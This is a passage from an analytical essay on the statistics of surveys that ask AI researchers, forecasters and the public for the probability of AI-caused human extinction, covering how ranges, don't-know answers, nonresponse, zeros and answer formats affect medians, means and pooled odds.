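Using the lower end gives 10% for both questions, which hides that the respondent allowed for a much higher risk in the second. The other two methods both give 50% for the second range because it is symmetrical around 50%, but their results differ for ranges near zero. For a range of 0.1% to 10%, the midpoint is 5.05% and the geometric mean of odds is 1.0%. The dispute over how to average different people's answers therefore also applies to a single person's range.

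How a range should be recorded depends on what the respondent meant. If every value in the range seems equally plausible to them, the law of total probability gives the midpoint. But a range of 10% to 90% may mean little more than "I don't know", and recording it as 50% turns it into a claim that disaster is as likely as not.

In this survey the choice would hardly have mattered. If the other 43 answers to the second question averaged 40%, adding a 44th answer of either 10% or 90% would move the mean by about one point.

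Some of the people who gave single numbers were just as unsure. Many told Bensinger that their probabilities were uncertain or unstable. One answered 50% to the second question, then said that on the most plausible narrow reading it might be more like 15%. Another gave 20% twice, as a compromise between two readings of "drastically less" that would have led to a higher and a lower answer. The chart includes both of these people but omits the person who spelled out the uncertainty.

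Bensinger also had to guess what some numbers meant. Most people wrote fractions such as 0.2, but one wrote "80" and "70", which Bensinger safely read as percentages. An answer of "0.5" in a percentage box is harder to interpret, because it could mean half a percent or an even chance.

### When everyone ticks a range

The organisers of the 2026 Harvard event gave the audience seven ranges to choose from, with no "Don't know" option. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* uses the midpoints of these ranges, from 2.5% for "Under 5%" to 97.5% for "Above 95%".

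No range was more than 20 points wide, so the midpoint can't be more than 10 points from what a person would have typed, and the same limit applies to the mean. The error in the geometric mean of odds can be much larger. In a group of 89, the number of people who answered both before and after the event, counting a single answer of one in a million as 2.5% would raise the pooled odds by about 12%.

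These ranges would have badly distorted ESPAI's results. Its median answer was 5%, the bottom of the "5–20%" range, so the organisers' method would have recorded it as 12.5%.

Ranges also make it harder to measure changes of opinion. After the event, 61% of the 89 people ticked the same range as before, which would include anyone who had moved from 41% to 59%. A move from 39% to 41% would count as a rise of 20 points.

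The organisers had another way to find out who was guessing, because they asked people how confident they were in their estimate, on a five-point scale that started at "Not at all confident (pure guess)". Only 17% were very or completely confident before the event, and 28% afterwards. A question like this lets people who are guessing say so and still give a number, and analysts can check whether their answers differ from the rest.

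Going further and giving confident people more weight would be risky. The event lasted about an hour and centred on a talk arguing that advanced AI could cause extinction. People whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident, and confidence grew most among those who knew little about the subject beforehand.

### Limits and ranges in public statements

Experts who speak in public don't have to give an exact figure, and they often give only a limit. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at the AI company Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade" (full statement in Axios, *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*, 2026). An estimate of 11% would fit that statement, and so would one of 90%.

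This lower limit still places Hubinger above ESPAI's median of 5% and among the people who give at least 10%. It also holds for ESPAI's general question, which has no deadline and includes permanent disempowerment, because both differences can only raise the probability. By contrast, "under 20%" could be on either side of a 5% median. Some one-sided answers can therefore be included as given when calculating a median or the share of people at or above a threshold, but including any of them in the mean of probabilities or the geometric mean of odds requires inventing a number.

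Secondhand accounts can also omit the limits of an estimate. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, described the warnings from Anthropic's researchers as an acknowledgement of a "non-zero chance", which could mean anything from one in a trillion to 90% or more.

Scribner also reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has estimated a 10% to 25% chance of a catastrophic outcome. The midpoint is 17.5%, and taking the geometric mean of the odds at the two ends gives 16.1%. But when an interviewer asked Amodei for a probability in September 2025, he gave a 25% chance "that things go really, really badly", according to Windows Central, which matches the top of his range. He may have had a different outcome in mind, but the example is a reason not to assume that people who give a range believe the middle of it.

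A refusal can contain an opinion too. The AI researcher Yann LeCun calls any guess a wild one, but also says that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". This sets an upper limit, but to put a number on it we would need to know how likely he thinks a nuclear holocaust is. Geoffrey Hinton has similar doubts about guessing, yet gives 10% to 20%. An analyst who keeps only numerical answers would include Hinton and drop LeCun, the less worried of the two.

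Other refusals, like Dietterich's, needn't mean a low answer.

### When 50% means "no idea"

Some people with no estimate write 50%, as the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin pointed out in 1999. In conversation, "fifty-fifty" often means "I don't know", and people write 50% to mean the same thing when a survey asks for a percentage. They do this more when they have to give their own number than when they mark a point on a scale from 0% to 100%.

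Bruine de Bruin and Katherine Carman tested the idea more directly in 2012. They asked 1,020 people for the probability that they would live or die in the next ten years, then asked whether each answer was a good estimate or whether they didn't know the chances. People who answered 50% were more likely than others to say they didn't know.

ESPAI's extinction questions require a typed number, and people answer 50% to mean "don't know" more often in that format. But Bruine de Bruin and Carman found this habit mainly among people with less education and weaker number skills, a description that doesn't fit most AI researchers. ESPAI also used labelled ranges for a question about whether AI research done by AI would make technological progress more than ten times faster. AI Impacts reports that 24% chose "about even chance (41-60%)" and the same share chose "unlikely", so answers did not cluster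 in the middle.

Most researchers think extinction is unlikely, so an expert who answers 50% to mean "no idea" is counted as very worried. If the 50% in the nine-expert example meant "don't know", removing it lowers the median from 5% to 3%, the mean from 19.6% to 15.8% and the geometric mean of odds from 1.3% to 0.8%. If 5% of the people who answered ESPAI's general question had answered 50% for this reason, removing them would lower the mean from 16.2% to 14.4%, but the median would probably stay at 5%.

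At the Harvard event, the middle range was labelled "roughly a coin flip", and people with no idea may well have ticked it. Because the audience's mean was 50.5%, their answers would hardly have changed it, but they could have made the audience seem to share a belief in even odds when some members had no view.

Deleting every 50% answer would be a mistake, because some people mean it. A follow-up question such as Bruine de Bruin and Carman's can separate them from people who say 50% because they don't know, but only if the researchers ask it when they collect the answers.

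### Offering a don't-know option

Researchers could also offer "don't know" as an answer from the start. In public opinion experiments in the 1970s, Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser found that many more people chose this answer when the question offered it, often about a fifth of the sample. The balance of opinion among everyone else usually changed little.

In 2002 Jon Krosnick and colleagues reported that offering a don't-know option didn't improve the quality of the remaining answers. They argued that many people who choose it have an opinion but want to avoid the effort of working it out. That temptation is presumably strong on a subject as difficult as human extinction.

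We also can't assume that the balance would stay the same for AI risk, because the people most likely to choose "don't know" seem to give lower numbers. Grace and colleagues asked ESPAI respondents how much they had thought about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. The median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5% among those who had thought about these impacts little or very little, and 9% among those who had thought about them a lot or a great deal.

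If a don't-know option mainly drew people away from the first group, the published median could rise without anyone becoming more worried. The new median wouldn't necessarily reflect better-informed views either. Grace and colleagues point out that some people may think a lot about these machines because they were already concerned. Anyone comparing a survey that offers "don't know" with one that doesn't would need to know how many people chose it and, ideally, how much thought those people had given the subject.

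## How far missing answers could move the published figures

An analyst who leaves out blanks and don't-knows is assuming something about how the people who gave no number would have answered. In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin set out the distinctions researchers still use to describe such assumptions.

Answers are missing completely at random if their absence has nothing to do with the respondent's opinion or anything else about the person. ESPAI assigned question wordings at random, so the gaps this left are of this kind and the analyst can ignore them.

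Answers may also be missing at random given known traits, which statisticians confusingly shorten to "missing at random". This means some groups reply more often than others, but within each group the people who reply resemble the people who don't. Suppose a survey goes to 1,000 academics, who would give an average of 10%, and 1,000 industry researchers, who would give an average of 20%. If 200 academics and 100 industry researchers reply, the mean of their answers is 13.3%. Counting each industry answer twice corrects the mean to 15%.

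The hardest case is when people don't respond because of the answer they would have given, such as a risk of one in a million. Thomas Dietterich's refusal to take ESPAI because of its premises may be an example. Weighting by job or country can't fully correct for this, because nonrespondents' views differ from those of colleagues with the same job in the same country. Researchers also can't tell from the collected answers whether this has happened.

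### Worst-case bounds

Since the late 1980s the economist Charles Manski has argued that analysts should start with no assumption about the missing answers. They calculate the result twice, once with every missing answer at its lowest possible value and once with every one at its highest. The true result must lie between the two. If a share *r* of people answered and their mean was *M*, the bounds on the mean for the whole group are:

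lowest = r × M

highest = r × M + (1 − r) × 100%

The distance between them is always the share of answers that are missing.

Suppose two more experts join the nine in the earlier example, and both say "don't know".

| The two don't-knows | Median | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out | 5% | 19.6% | 1.3% |
| Both counted as 0% | 1% | 16.0% | no lower limit above 0% |
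| Both counted as 50% | 10% | 25.1% | 2.8% |
| Both counted as 100% | 10% | 34.2% | no upper limit below 100% |

The median can be anywhere from 1% to 10%, and the mean from 16.0% to 34.2%. Counting a don't-know as 50% raises the median as much as counting it as certain catastrophe, so it isn't a neutral choice.

The geometric mean of odds has no useful bounds unless the analyst limits how close answers can be to 0% or 100%, and the bounds then depend on that limit. With a limit of one in a million, the result lies between 0.24% and 26.5%. With a limit of one in a billion, it lies between 0.07% and 55.9%.

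The bounds are much wider than the plausible range because they allow for both experts who didn't answer being certain of catastrophe, which nobody expects. If an analyst assumes that both would have answered between 1% and 50%, the mean must lie between 16.2% and 25.1%, and the geometric mean of odds between 1.3% and 2.8%. The median could still be anywhere from 1% to 10%. Manski argues that, in general, stronger assumptions narrow the bounds but make the conclusion less credible.

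### Skipped questions in ESPAI

Skipped questions can't have changed the 2023 ESPAI results much, because an average of 96% of the people who saw each question answered it. The most skipped question, which 90.3% answered, was about when machines could take over the job of AI researcher. AI Impacts reports that 97% of respondents answered the five-outcome question and 95% answered one of the three extinction questions.

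AI Impacts worked out a worst case for the medians. About 5% of respondents left before the end. This case assumes that they were the least worried 5%, and that the least worried 5% of those who remained skipped the extinction question. Adding these people back at the bottom of the sorted list moves its middle down. The true median would then be the answer now at the 47.5th percentile for the five-outcome question and the answer now at the 45th for the three extinction questions combined, both of which are 5%.

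This calculation assumes that the missing people were sceptics. If they were instead the most worried, the true median for the combined extinction questions would be the answer now at about the 55th percentile. Roughly 47% of the answers were 10% or more, so that median would be at least 10%. If nobody had skipped these questions, the median could therefore have been twice as high as the published one, but not lower.

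For the general extinction question, a mean of 16.2% with 5% of answers missing would become about 15.4% if every missing answer were 0%, and about 20.4% if every one were 100%. The upper bound is further from the mean because the mean is much closer to 0% than to 100%.

Missing answers could have moved the 2022 survey's figures more, because only 73% of its respondents finished. If the other 27% all didn't answer the general extinction question, their answers could have moved the mean from 15.7% to anywhere between about 11% and 39%.

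### The 85% who never answered

Most of the people whose answers are missing never reached a question. The table uses figures from Grace and colleagues to show how many people remained at each stage of the 2023 survey, from the list of names to the last page.

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected from publications | about 21,800 |
| Email addresses found | 20,066 |
| Working addresses | 18,459 |
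| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Finished | 2,650 |

The 15% response rate is the 2,778 people who answered at least one question, divided by the 18,459 working addresses. According to AI Impacts, "finished" appears to mean that a person saw the last question, so people who finished may have skipped earlier questions.

A response rate of 15% is ordinary for a survey like this. Grace and colleagues cite a 2003 analysis of 199 surveys, in which the median response rate was 26% but the expected rate for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people was about 10%. Still, 85% of the answers are unknown. If everyone had answered, the mean could have been anywhere from about 2.4% to 87%, instead of the published 16.2%. The median could have been anywhere from 0% to 100%, because nonrespondents outnumber respondents.

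Inviting ten times as many researchers would shrink the already small random error in the mean, but if the response rate stayed the same, the bounds would still be 85 points apart. They are even wider for the UCL survey because its response rate was lower.

It is more useful to ask what the mean would be under particular assumptions about the people who didn't respond.

| Mean answer nonrespondents would have given | Mean for everyone contacted |
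|---|---|
| 5% | 6.7% |
| 8.1% (half the respondents' mean) | 9.3% |
| 16.2% (the same) | 16.2% |
| 25% | 23.7% |

Nonrespondents make up 85% of the group, so their views largely determine the mean for everyone. Quoting 16.2% as the view of the profession therefore relies almost entirely on the assumption that nonrespondents would have answered like those who replied.

### What would bring the median below 5%

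The same reasoning gives a tipping point for the median. On the five-outcome question, 57.8% of respondents gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%. The median for everyone contacted stays at 5% or above as long as at least half of them would have done the same. If *x* is the share of nonrespondents who would have given at least 5%, the tipping point is where:

0.15 × 57.8% + 0.85 × x = 50%

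The median would fall below 5% if fewer than about 48.6% of nonrespondents would have given a probability of at least 5%. That is only nine percentage points below the share of respondents who did.

Some groups of respondents come close to that figure. Grace and colleagues broke down the answers by seniority because they worried senior researchers might be too busy to take part.

| Group | Gave "extremely bad" outcomes at least 5% |
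|---|---|
| All respondents | 57.8% |
| At least 100 citations | 62.3% |
| At least 1,000 citations | 59.0% |
| At least 10,000 citations | 56.3% |
| Began a PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| At least 10 years in current field | 51.4% |
| At least 20 years in current field | 48.0% |

Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority made little difference. That is fair when seniority is measured by citations, but the share falls steadily with time in the field. If all the nonrespondents had answered like people with at least 20 years' experience, the median for everyone would have been just below 5%. Most nonrespondents surely have less experience than that, so seniority is unlikely to explain who is missing. But the difference between respondents and nonrespondents needed to move the median below 5% is no bigger than differences that already exist within the profession.

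Some nonrespondents may have avoided the survey because of their opinions. Suppose they would all have given less than 5%, while the other nonrespondents would have answered like the respondents. The median would then fall below 5% if the first group made up more than about 16% of nonrespondents. AI Impacts suggests, from twelve explanations it collected in 2024, that something like 10% stayed away for such reasons, which would leave the median at 5%. But twelve explanations are too few to show whether the true share is above 16%.

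Missing answers could also raise the median. On the general extinction question, 47% of respondents gave 10% or more. If at least 50.5% of nonrespondents would have done so, the median for everyone would be 10% or higher. That share is less than four percentage points above the respondents' share, so a smaller difference between the two groups would be needed to double the published median of 5% than to lower it.

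### How much more often worried people would have to reply

At the tipping point, where the true share giving at least 5% is exactly half, people with those views would have responded about 1.4 times as often as everyone else, with response rates of roughly 17% and 13%.

In comments on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considered a much larger difference in response rates. About 40% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. If researchers with that level of concern were three times as likely to respond as other researchers, the true share would be about 20%. Christiano called that a significant revision, though perhaps no larger than other sources of error in the survey.

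But in the same discussion, on a copy of the AI Impacts post, he also said that a threefold difference was implausibly large and that even a twofold one would surprise him. The invitation described the survey as about progress in AI, so opinions about catastrophe had no obvious way to affect who replied. If such an indirect influence could double someone's chance of replying, many other opinions and traits should have equally large effects, and they can't all have them at once.

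This argument is convincing against a twofold difference in response rates but much weaker against a 1.4-fold one. Grace and colleagues found that authors with at least 1,000 citations responded at only 69% of the overall rate, so differences of that size do occur. But highly cited authors are probably busier, and there is less reason to expect an opinion that the invitation never mentions to affect response rates as much.

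Concern could be rare among AI researchers only if response rates differed very widely. If only one in ten researchers gave "extremely bad" outcomes a 5% chance or more, those researchers would have had to respond about twelve times as often as the rest to produce the survey's results. The survey is therefore much better evidence that many AI researchers see a real risk than that the median researcher puts it at exactly 5%.

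### What researchers knew before they opened the survey

People can decline a survey because of its content only if they know or guess what it contains. The 2023 invitation gave the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risks. But it linked to earlier ESPAI surveys and named some of the organisers and their affiliations, so a curious recipient could have worked out more.

AI Impacts doubts that many people responded because they recognised the organisers. In 2022 it sent invitations with different combinations of logos, including those of Oxford University and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and each combination got a response rate of 8% to 9% before reminders. It admits this wasn't a careful experiment, because other parts of the invitation changed too. It also points out that the 2016 survey, run when the organisers were much less well known, had the same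 5% median for "extremely bad" outcomes.

The 492 people who opened the 2023 survey but answered nothing are a special case because they may have seen some questions. They could view up to three pages before having to answer anything, and only the third mentioned human extinction. Adding just these people to the respondents would bring the median below 5% only if fewer than about 35 of them (7%) would have given at least 5%. That is very unlikely, since many of them probably left before reaching the third page.

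Of the people who started the survey, 95% finished it. If questions about extinction drove sceptics away, many should have quit on reaching them. AI Impacts therefore infers that few people could have declined the whole survey merely because they expected such questions. This is reasonable but not conclusive, because someone who has already spent ten minutes on a survey and wants the $50 may put up with a question that would have stopped them from starting.

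The payment probably reduced bias, because it gave people a reason to take part that had nothing to do with their views on AI, although money means less to a well-paid industry researcher than to a student. AI Impacts first tested the payment by offering $50 to a random 5% of the list and nothing to another random 5%. The paid group responded at a substantially higher rate, so AI Impacts extended the offer to everyone.

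### Who was less likely to respond

AI Impacts compared random samples of 369 respondents and 589 nonrespondents, using public information on their gender, region, citations, PhD start year, and whether they worked in industry or academia.

Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among nonrespondents, and women were 66% as common. Highly cited authors also responded at a lower rate, and people in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate.

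These differences matter only if the groups also disagree about the risk. Industry and academic researchers both gave a median of 5% on the extinction questions, so having too few from industry shouldn't change the overall median much. Highly cited authors were, if anything, slightly more likely than other respondents to give "extremely bad" outcomes at least a 5% chance.

Women generally expected less extreme outcomes, both good and bad, but they made up only about a tenth of either sample. Suppose 10% of nonrespondents and 6.6% of respondents are women. Even if women's average estimate were ten points lower than men's, correcting the imbalance would lower the mean by only about 0.3 points.

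People who had studied in Asia as undergraduates gave a median answer of 10% on the extinction questions, and those who had studied in North America or Europe gave 5%. Including more people who had studied in Asia would raise the result. AI Impacts notes that this is the opposite of the bias critics usually suspect.

If answers are missing at random given these traits, the published median is about right or slightly too low. But the comparison can't show whether people's opinions affected who answered within each group, because AI Impacts could look up nonrespondents' employers and citations but not their probabilities of human extinction.

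### People who had thought little about the topic

In ESPAI, only 10.3% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, which the survey described as having a particular interest in the topic. Even if all of them had given "extremely bad" outcomes a probability of at least 5%, removing them would still leave about 53% of the remaining respondents at 5% or higher, and the median would still be 5%.

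AI Impacts puts more weight on respondents who had thought about the topic "a little" or "very little", whose median on the extinction questions was also 5%. The survey described "a little" as the topic having come up in conversation a few times. Someone with so little interest is unlikely to spend 15 minutes on a survey out of fear of AI, so the 5% median can't be due to people with a strong interest in the risk.

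This is the best evidence against the suspicion that worried researchers answered the survey in disproportionate numbers. It is weaker evidence on whether sceptics disproportionately failed to respond. A researcher who has thought hard about AI catastrophe and dismissed it would belong with those who had thought "a lot" or "a great deal", whose median was 9%. If many such researchers didn't respond, that 9% is too high, and the figure for the whole profession may be too.

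The percentages in one appendix table of the survey paper, which show a much bigger split, can't be right. According to the table, 71% of those who had thought a lot or a great deal gave "extremely bad" outcomes a probability above 10%, compared with 34% of those who had thought little. The groups contained 1,113 and 621 people, so about 1,000 of them would have given more than 10%. But the paper's headline figure of 38% implies that only about 1,030 of all 2,704 people who answered gave 10% or more, which would leave fewer than 30 among the other 970.

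The same appendix gives a median of 5% for both groups on this question, which is impossible if 71% of one group answered more than 10%. The table appears unchanged in the 2024 preprint by Grace and colleagues and the 2025 journal version. Until someone recalculates it from the survey's public data, it is not a sound basis for estimating how much interest in the topic affects the results.

### Paying more for fewer missing answers

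A reader of *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* suggested contacting a random sample of, say, 4,000 people and offering each much more money, such as $100. AI Impacts also says it could learn more about the remaining bias by paying some people much more than $50 and comparing the results.

A smaller sample with a higher response rate would have more random error but much narrower worst-case bounds. Suppose 60% of the 4,000 replied and gave the same answers as ESPAI's respondents. The bounds on the mean would be 9.7% and 49.7%, compared with 2.4% and 87% for ESPAI. The median for "extremely bad" outcomes would fall below 5% only if fewer than 38% of nonrespondents would have given at least 5%. That share is almost 20 points lower than among respondents, whereas in ESPAI a difference of about nine points would be enough.

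The extra people's answers would also help show whether missing answers bias the published figure. If people who reply only for $100 give the same median as people who reply for $50, those who never reply are less likely to hold very different views. If the median falls as the payment rises, the published figure is probably too high.

### A survey of AI safety leaders

Who is invited to a survey can affect the results more than who replies. In February 2026, the organisers of a summit for leaders in AI safety and the wider study of existential risk asked attendees for the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. The published results cover 59 people. The median answer was 25% and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and nobody answered below 5%.

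The closest ESPAI question, about the next hundred years, had a median of 5% and a mean of 14.4% in 2023. The two surveys are more than two years apart, and the summit's question covered every cause of extinction or disempowerment, not only AI. But the main reason for the gap is probably that the surveys asked different groups of people.

No weighting could make these answers represent the views of AI researchers in general. One critic objected that the organisers had chosen attendees partly because they shared a particular cluster of views, then circulated essays promoting some of those views before the poll. An organiser replied that many attendees had probably answered before reading the essays, and that the results showed a wide range of opinion.

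The 59 also include only people who agreed to have their answers published. The organisers' report doesn't give the number of people asked or the number who answered but didn't consent to publication, so nobody can calculate a response rate or worst-case bounds from it. If the organisers asked 100 people, the mean for all of them could be anywhere from about 20% to 61%. If they asked 200, the mean could be from about 10% to 81%, and the median could be anywhere from 0% to 100%.

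## Whether answers of zero or one in a million are real estimates

Someone who answers 0% may be certain that AI can't cause human extinction, or may have rounded down from 0.3%. Someone who answers one in a million may have multiplied several small probabilities together, or may just mean "very unlikely". The difference usually has little effect on the median or the mean. It matters much more for the geometric mean of odds, whose supporters see its use of the information in very low answers as a strength.

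### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The XPT is a good place to look for such answers because its participants had months to think and could enter extremely small probabilities. It ran from June to October 2022 with 169 forecasters. Morris (2023), in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, counts 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, though some summaries swap the two numbers. The experts came from several fields, and 29 of those who gave a probability of extinction from AI were AI specialists.

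The tournament had four stages. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them in teams of only experts or only superforecasters, then worked in mixed teams, and finally read another team's reasoning before finalising their forecasts. Forecasts about 2100 can't be checked in time to pay people for accuracy, so the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards forecasters for predicting what other forecasters will say. They also gave prizes for good written reasons.

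The extinction questions asked about a world population of 5,000 or fewer, a loss of about 99.99994% of humanity. Some participants doubted that an AI would bother to kill people in remote places, which is a reason to give extinction a very low probability even if you expect a terrible disaster. In a comment on Morris's post, Vasco Grilo guessed that many forecasters had actually estimated the chance of losing 99% to 99.99% of the population, which should be much more likely.

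The table shows the median forecasts of human extinction caused by AI.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

At least half of the superforecasters gave one in a million or less for 2030. Their median for 2100 was 3,800 times higher, which suggests that they weren't using one in a million just to mean "it won't happen".

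The individual forecasts for 2100 are much further apart than the medians. In the tournament's data, 163 people gave a probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Seven of them, including six superforecasters, said exactly 0%. Among the other 156, the 5th percentile was just under one in a million and the 95th percentile was 37%, about 390,000 times higher. The lowest answer above zero was about one in 100 billion, and the highest was about 92%.

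### What seven zeros can do

Without the zeros, the median of these forecasts is about 1% and the geometric mean of odds is about 0.45%. The geometric mean can include the zeros only if they are clipped to a small positive number, called the floor.

| Treatment of the seven zeros | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| Left out | 0.45% |
| Replaced with one in a million | 0.31% |
| Replaced with one in a billion | 0.23% |
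| Replaced with one in a quadrillion | 0.13% |

The zeros make up only 4% of the answers, but the choice of how to treat them can change the result more than threefold.

The size of the effect follows from the formula. Suppose a share *z* of the answers are zero. Making the floor a thousand times lower reduces the base-ten log-odds of each of those answers by 3, so the average falls by 3*z*:

new pooled odds = old pooled odds × 10^(−3z) = old pooled odds × 1000^(−z)

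If 20% of the answers are zero, the pooled odds fall to about a quarter of their previous value, and if half are zero, to about 3% of it. The same formula gives the drop of a little more than half in the earlier example, where one answer in nine went from one in a million to one in a billion.

The pooled figure keeps moving towards zero as the floor gets lower. ESPAI has the same problem as the XPT. Kauk found that the middle 90% of answers to ESPAI's general extinction question started at 0%, so roughly one respondent in twenty, or more, answered 0%. Each thousandfold cut in the floor would therefore reduce ESPAI's pooled odds by about 30% or more.

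Answers of 100% have the opposite effect to zeros, and would cancel out an equal number of them if the analyst used matching limits at both ends. ESPAI had some answers of 100%, but the XPT question had none to offset its seven zeros.

### Excluding, clipping and winsorizing

Analysts commonly exclude zeros, raise them to a chosen minimum (clipping), or winsorize the answers, which means replacing the most extreme ones at both ends with less extreme ones from the same data. The table applies each method to the nine answers used earlier, with the lowest changed to 0%. Winsorizing here replaces the lowest answer with the second lowest and the highest with the second highest.

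| Treatment | Median | Mean of probabilities | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude the zero | 7.5% | 22.0% | 4.2% |
| Clip at one in a thousand | 5% | 19.6% | 3.6% |
| Clip at one in a million | 5% | 19.6% | 1.3% |
| Clip at one in a billion | 5% | 19.6% | 0.6% |
| Winsorize | 5% | 15.1% | 1.7% |

Analysts who exclude zeros usually argue that anyone who gives an open question a probability of exactly 0% isn't taking it seriously, which is sometimes unfair. One XPT participant recalled a teammate who said that humanity couldn't go extinct unless God decided to end the world. For someone who believes that, 0% is the right answer, though it has little to do with evidence about AI. Other people may type 0 because they think the risk is too small to bother with decimals. Excluding all zeros removes only sceptics, so it raises the pooled figure or leaves it unchanged under every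 pooling rule. An analyst who thinks nobody can be certain should at least exclude answers of 100% too.

Clipping keeps the sceptics in the calculation, but the analyst has to choose the floor, and the form of the survey can guide that choice. In a quick survey with a box for a percentage, 0 could easily mean 0.3%, so a floor of one in a billion would exaggerate many respondents' confidence. That floor would be more reasonable in the XPT, where respondents could enter probabilities as low as one in 100 billion and at least one did.

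Winsorizing sets its limits from the data. A common version raises the lowest 5% of answers to the 5th percentile and lowers the highest 5% to the 95th. This leaves zeros in place if the 5th percentile is itself zero, as it is for ESPAI's general question. It does remove the XPT's seven zeros, but it would replace them with roughly the ninth-lowest of the 163 answers, the second-lowest above zero. That answer is between one in 100 billion and one in a million, so the replacements might be almost as extreme as the zeros. Lowering the highest answers also reduces the mean in the example from 19.6% to 15.1%.

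Anyone who publishes a geometric mean of odds for a group with several zeros should show it with at least two floors (the small probabilities substituted for zero). If the results differ enough to lead to different decisions, the pooled figure depends more on the analyst's choice of floor than on the experts' answers.

### From 5% to 1 in 15 million

An experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute suggests that the doubt about extremely low answers also applies to ordinary ones. The institute surveyed 912 college graduates alongside the XPT. When the graduates answered in percentages, their median was 5% for human extinction by 2100 from any cause and 2% for extinction caused by AI.

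In a follow-up survey, the institute showed members of the same sample ten example probabilities. These included a 1 in 2 chance that a fair coin lands tails, a 1 in 300,000 chance of dying from lightning, and a 1 in 10 million chance that a random newborn becomes US president. Respondents then filled in X to give a "1-in-X" chance of each risk. The median was 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

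The first median had fallen by a factor of 750,000 and the second by a factor of 600,000. Using the median did not prevent these drops, because at least half of the respondents now gave tiny probabilities.

One explanation is that asking for a percentage raises people's answers. Most percentages in daily life are between 1% and 99%, so someone who thinks extinction is extremely unlikely but possible picks a small number in that range, such as 1% or 5%, and may not think of typing 0.00001%. If so, the lower answers are closer to what people believe.

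The other explanation is anchoring, in which people's guesses shift towards a number they have just seen. After reading about lightning and presidents, respondents may have assumed that they were expected to give odds of one in hundreds of thousands or millions. Their median estimate for extinction was close to the odds of a newborn becoming president.

The wording of a probability also affects how large it feels. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a 5% chance as less risky than a 1 in 20 chance. Someone who wants to express a tiny risk might choose a lower probability in the 1-in-X format, because 1 in 1,000 sounds more alarming than 0.1%. The paper recommends formats like "1 in X" for chances below 1%, where percentages need decimals. But it advises against comparing such chances when X differs, which respondents in the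 follow-up had to do.

The lower answers don't look like corrections of the higher ones. A chance of 1 in 15 million has to cover every cause of extinction, including nuclear war and asteroids. Among XPT participants who gave an answer above zero, the median for natural causes other than disease was about 1 in 20,000, which is 750 times higher. Many respondents probably had no particular number in mind either time.

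The experiment can't separate the two explanations because the institute changed the format and added the examples at the same time. Researchers could separate them by testing four groups, two answering in percentages and two in the 1-in-X format, and showing the examples of rare events to only one group in each pair. They could also test examples of more likely events, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five.

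### Other surveys of the public

In 2025, AI Impacts said it knew of only one observation of this effect. Some older surveys come close to a replication, but they make the result harder to interpret. *Public Opinion about Existential Risk* describes two surveys by Spencer Greenberg on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Both used the same wording and had more than 200 respondents each. The median was 1% in one and 0.00001% in the other, a 100,000-fold difference with no change of format.

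Respondents chose from eighteen options, six of them below 1%. If about half of the people in each survey picked one of these six and the rest picked 1% or more, a small change in who took part could have moved the median from one cluster to the other. A similar jump between clusters may explain part of the fall in the institute's experiment, since a median can drop by a factor of 750,000 even if many people hardly change their answers.

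A survey's answer options can also force answers upwards. In a 2015 survey by Randle and Eckersley, the lowest option was 1 in 100, labelled "No chance, almost no chance". Someone who thought extinction was impossible would have counted as giving it a 1% chance.

Surveys that use percentages sometimes agree. *Beliefs about the end of humanity* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2024) also found a US median of 5% for human extinction this century. But earlier polling by Rethink Priorities (2024) found a median of around 15% for extinction from AI by 2100, compared with the institute's 2%, although the most common answer in the Rethink Priorities poll was only about 1%. The agreement on 5% may also mean only that using percentages affects everyone's answers in the same way.

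### Would experts do the same?

Nobody has published the same experiment with AI experts or superforecasters. After the results came out, an employee of the institute, speaking personally, said they expected a weaker effect among XPT participants because most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are more used to converting between percentages and odds.

Even a weaker effect from the new format could be very large. A 1,000-fold cut would lower the superforecasters' median from 0.38% to about 1 in 260,000, and a 10,000-fold cut would lower the AI experts' median from 3% to about 1 in 330,000. If both happened, the gap between the two groups would almost disappear.

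The XPT's background material on AI risk may also have anchored some experts, because four of the seven earlier estimates it listed were 5%. It can't have had much influence on the superforecasters, whose median was less than a tenth of that.

### Can 5% mean one in a million?

In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Katja Grace argues that the experiment is no reason to dismiss ESPAI's median of 5%. Someone who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would more naturally type 0 or 1 than 5.

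Grace also argues that if 5% really means less than 1%, it isn't clear what 10% or 50% means. Many respondents gave those higher numbers, and it would be odd if one large group believed the risk was above 10% and another believed it was tiny, with hardly anyone in between. She adds that people who had thought a lot about smarter-than-human machines should have come across other rare events and lowered their estimates, but they gave slightly higher ones. This last point is weaker, since worry may have led them to think about the subject.

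Critics reply that the problem is the percentage scale, not rounding to whole numbers. Someone who thinks in percentages may choose 5% because it feels low on a scale that runs to 100%, and would be surprised to learn that it equals 1 in 20. This could be true of people who answer 5% even if it isn't true of those who answer 50%, so Grace's point about the rest of the distribution doesn't fully answer the objection.

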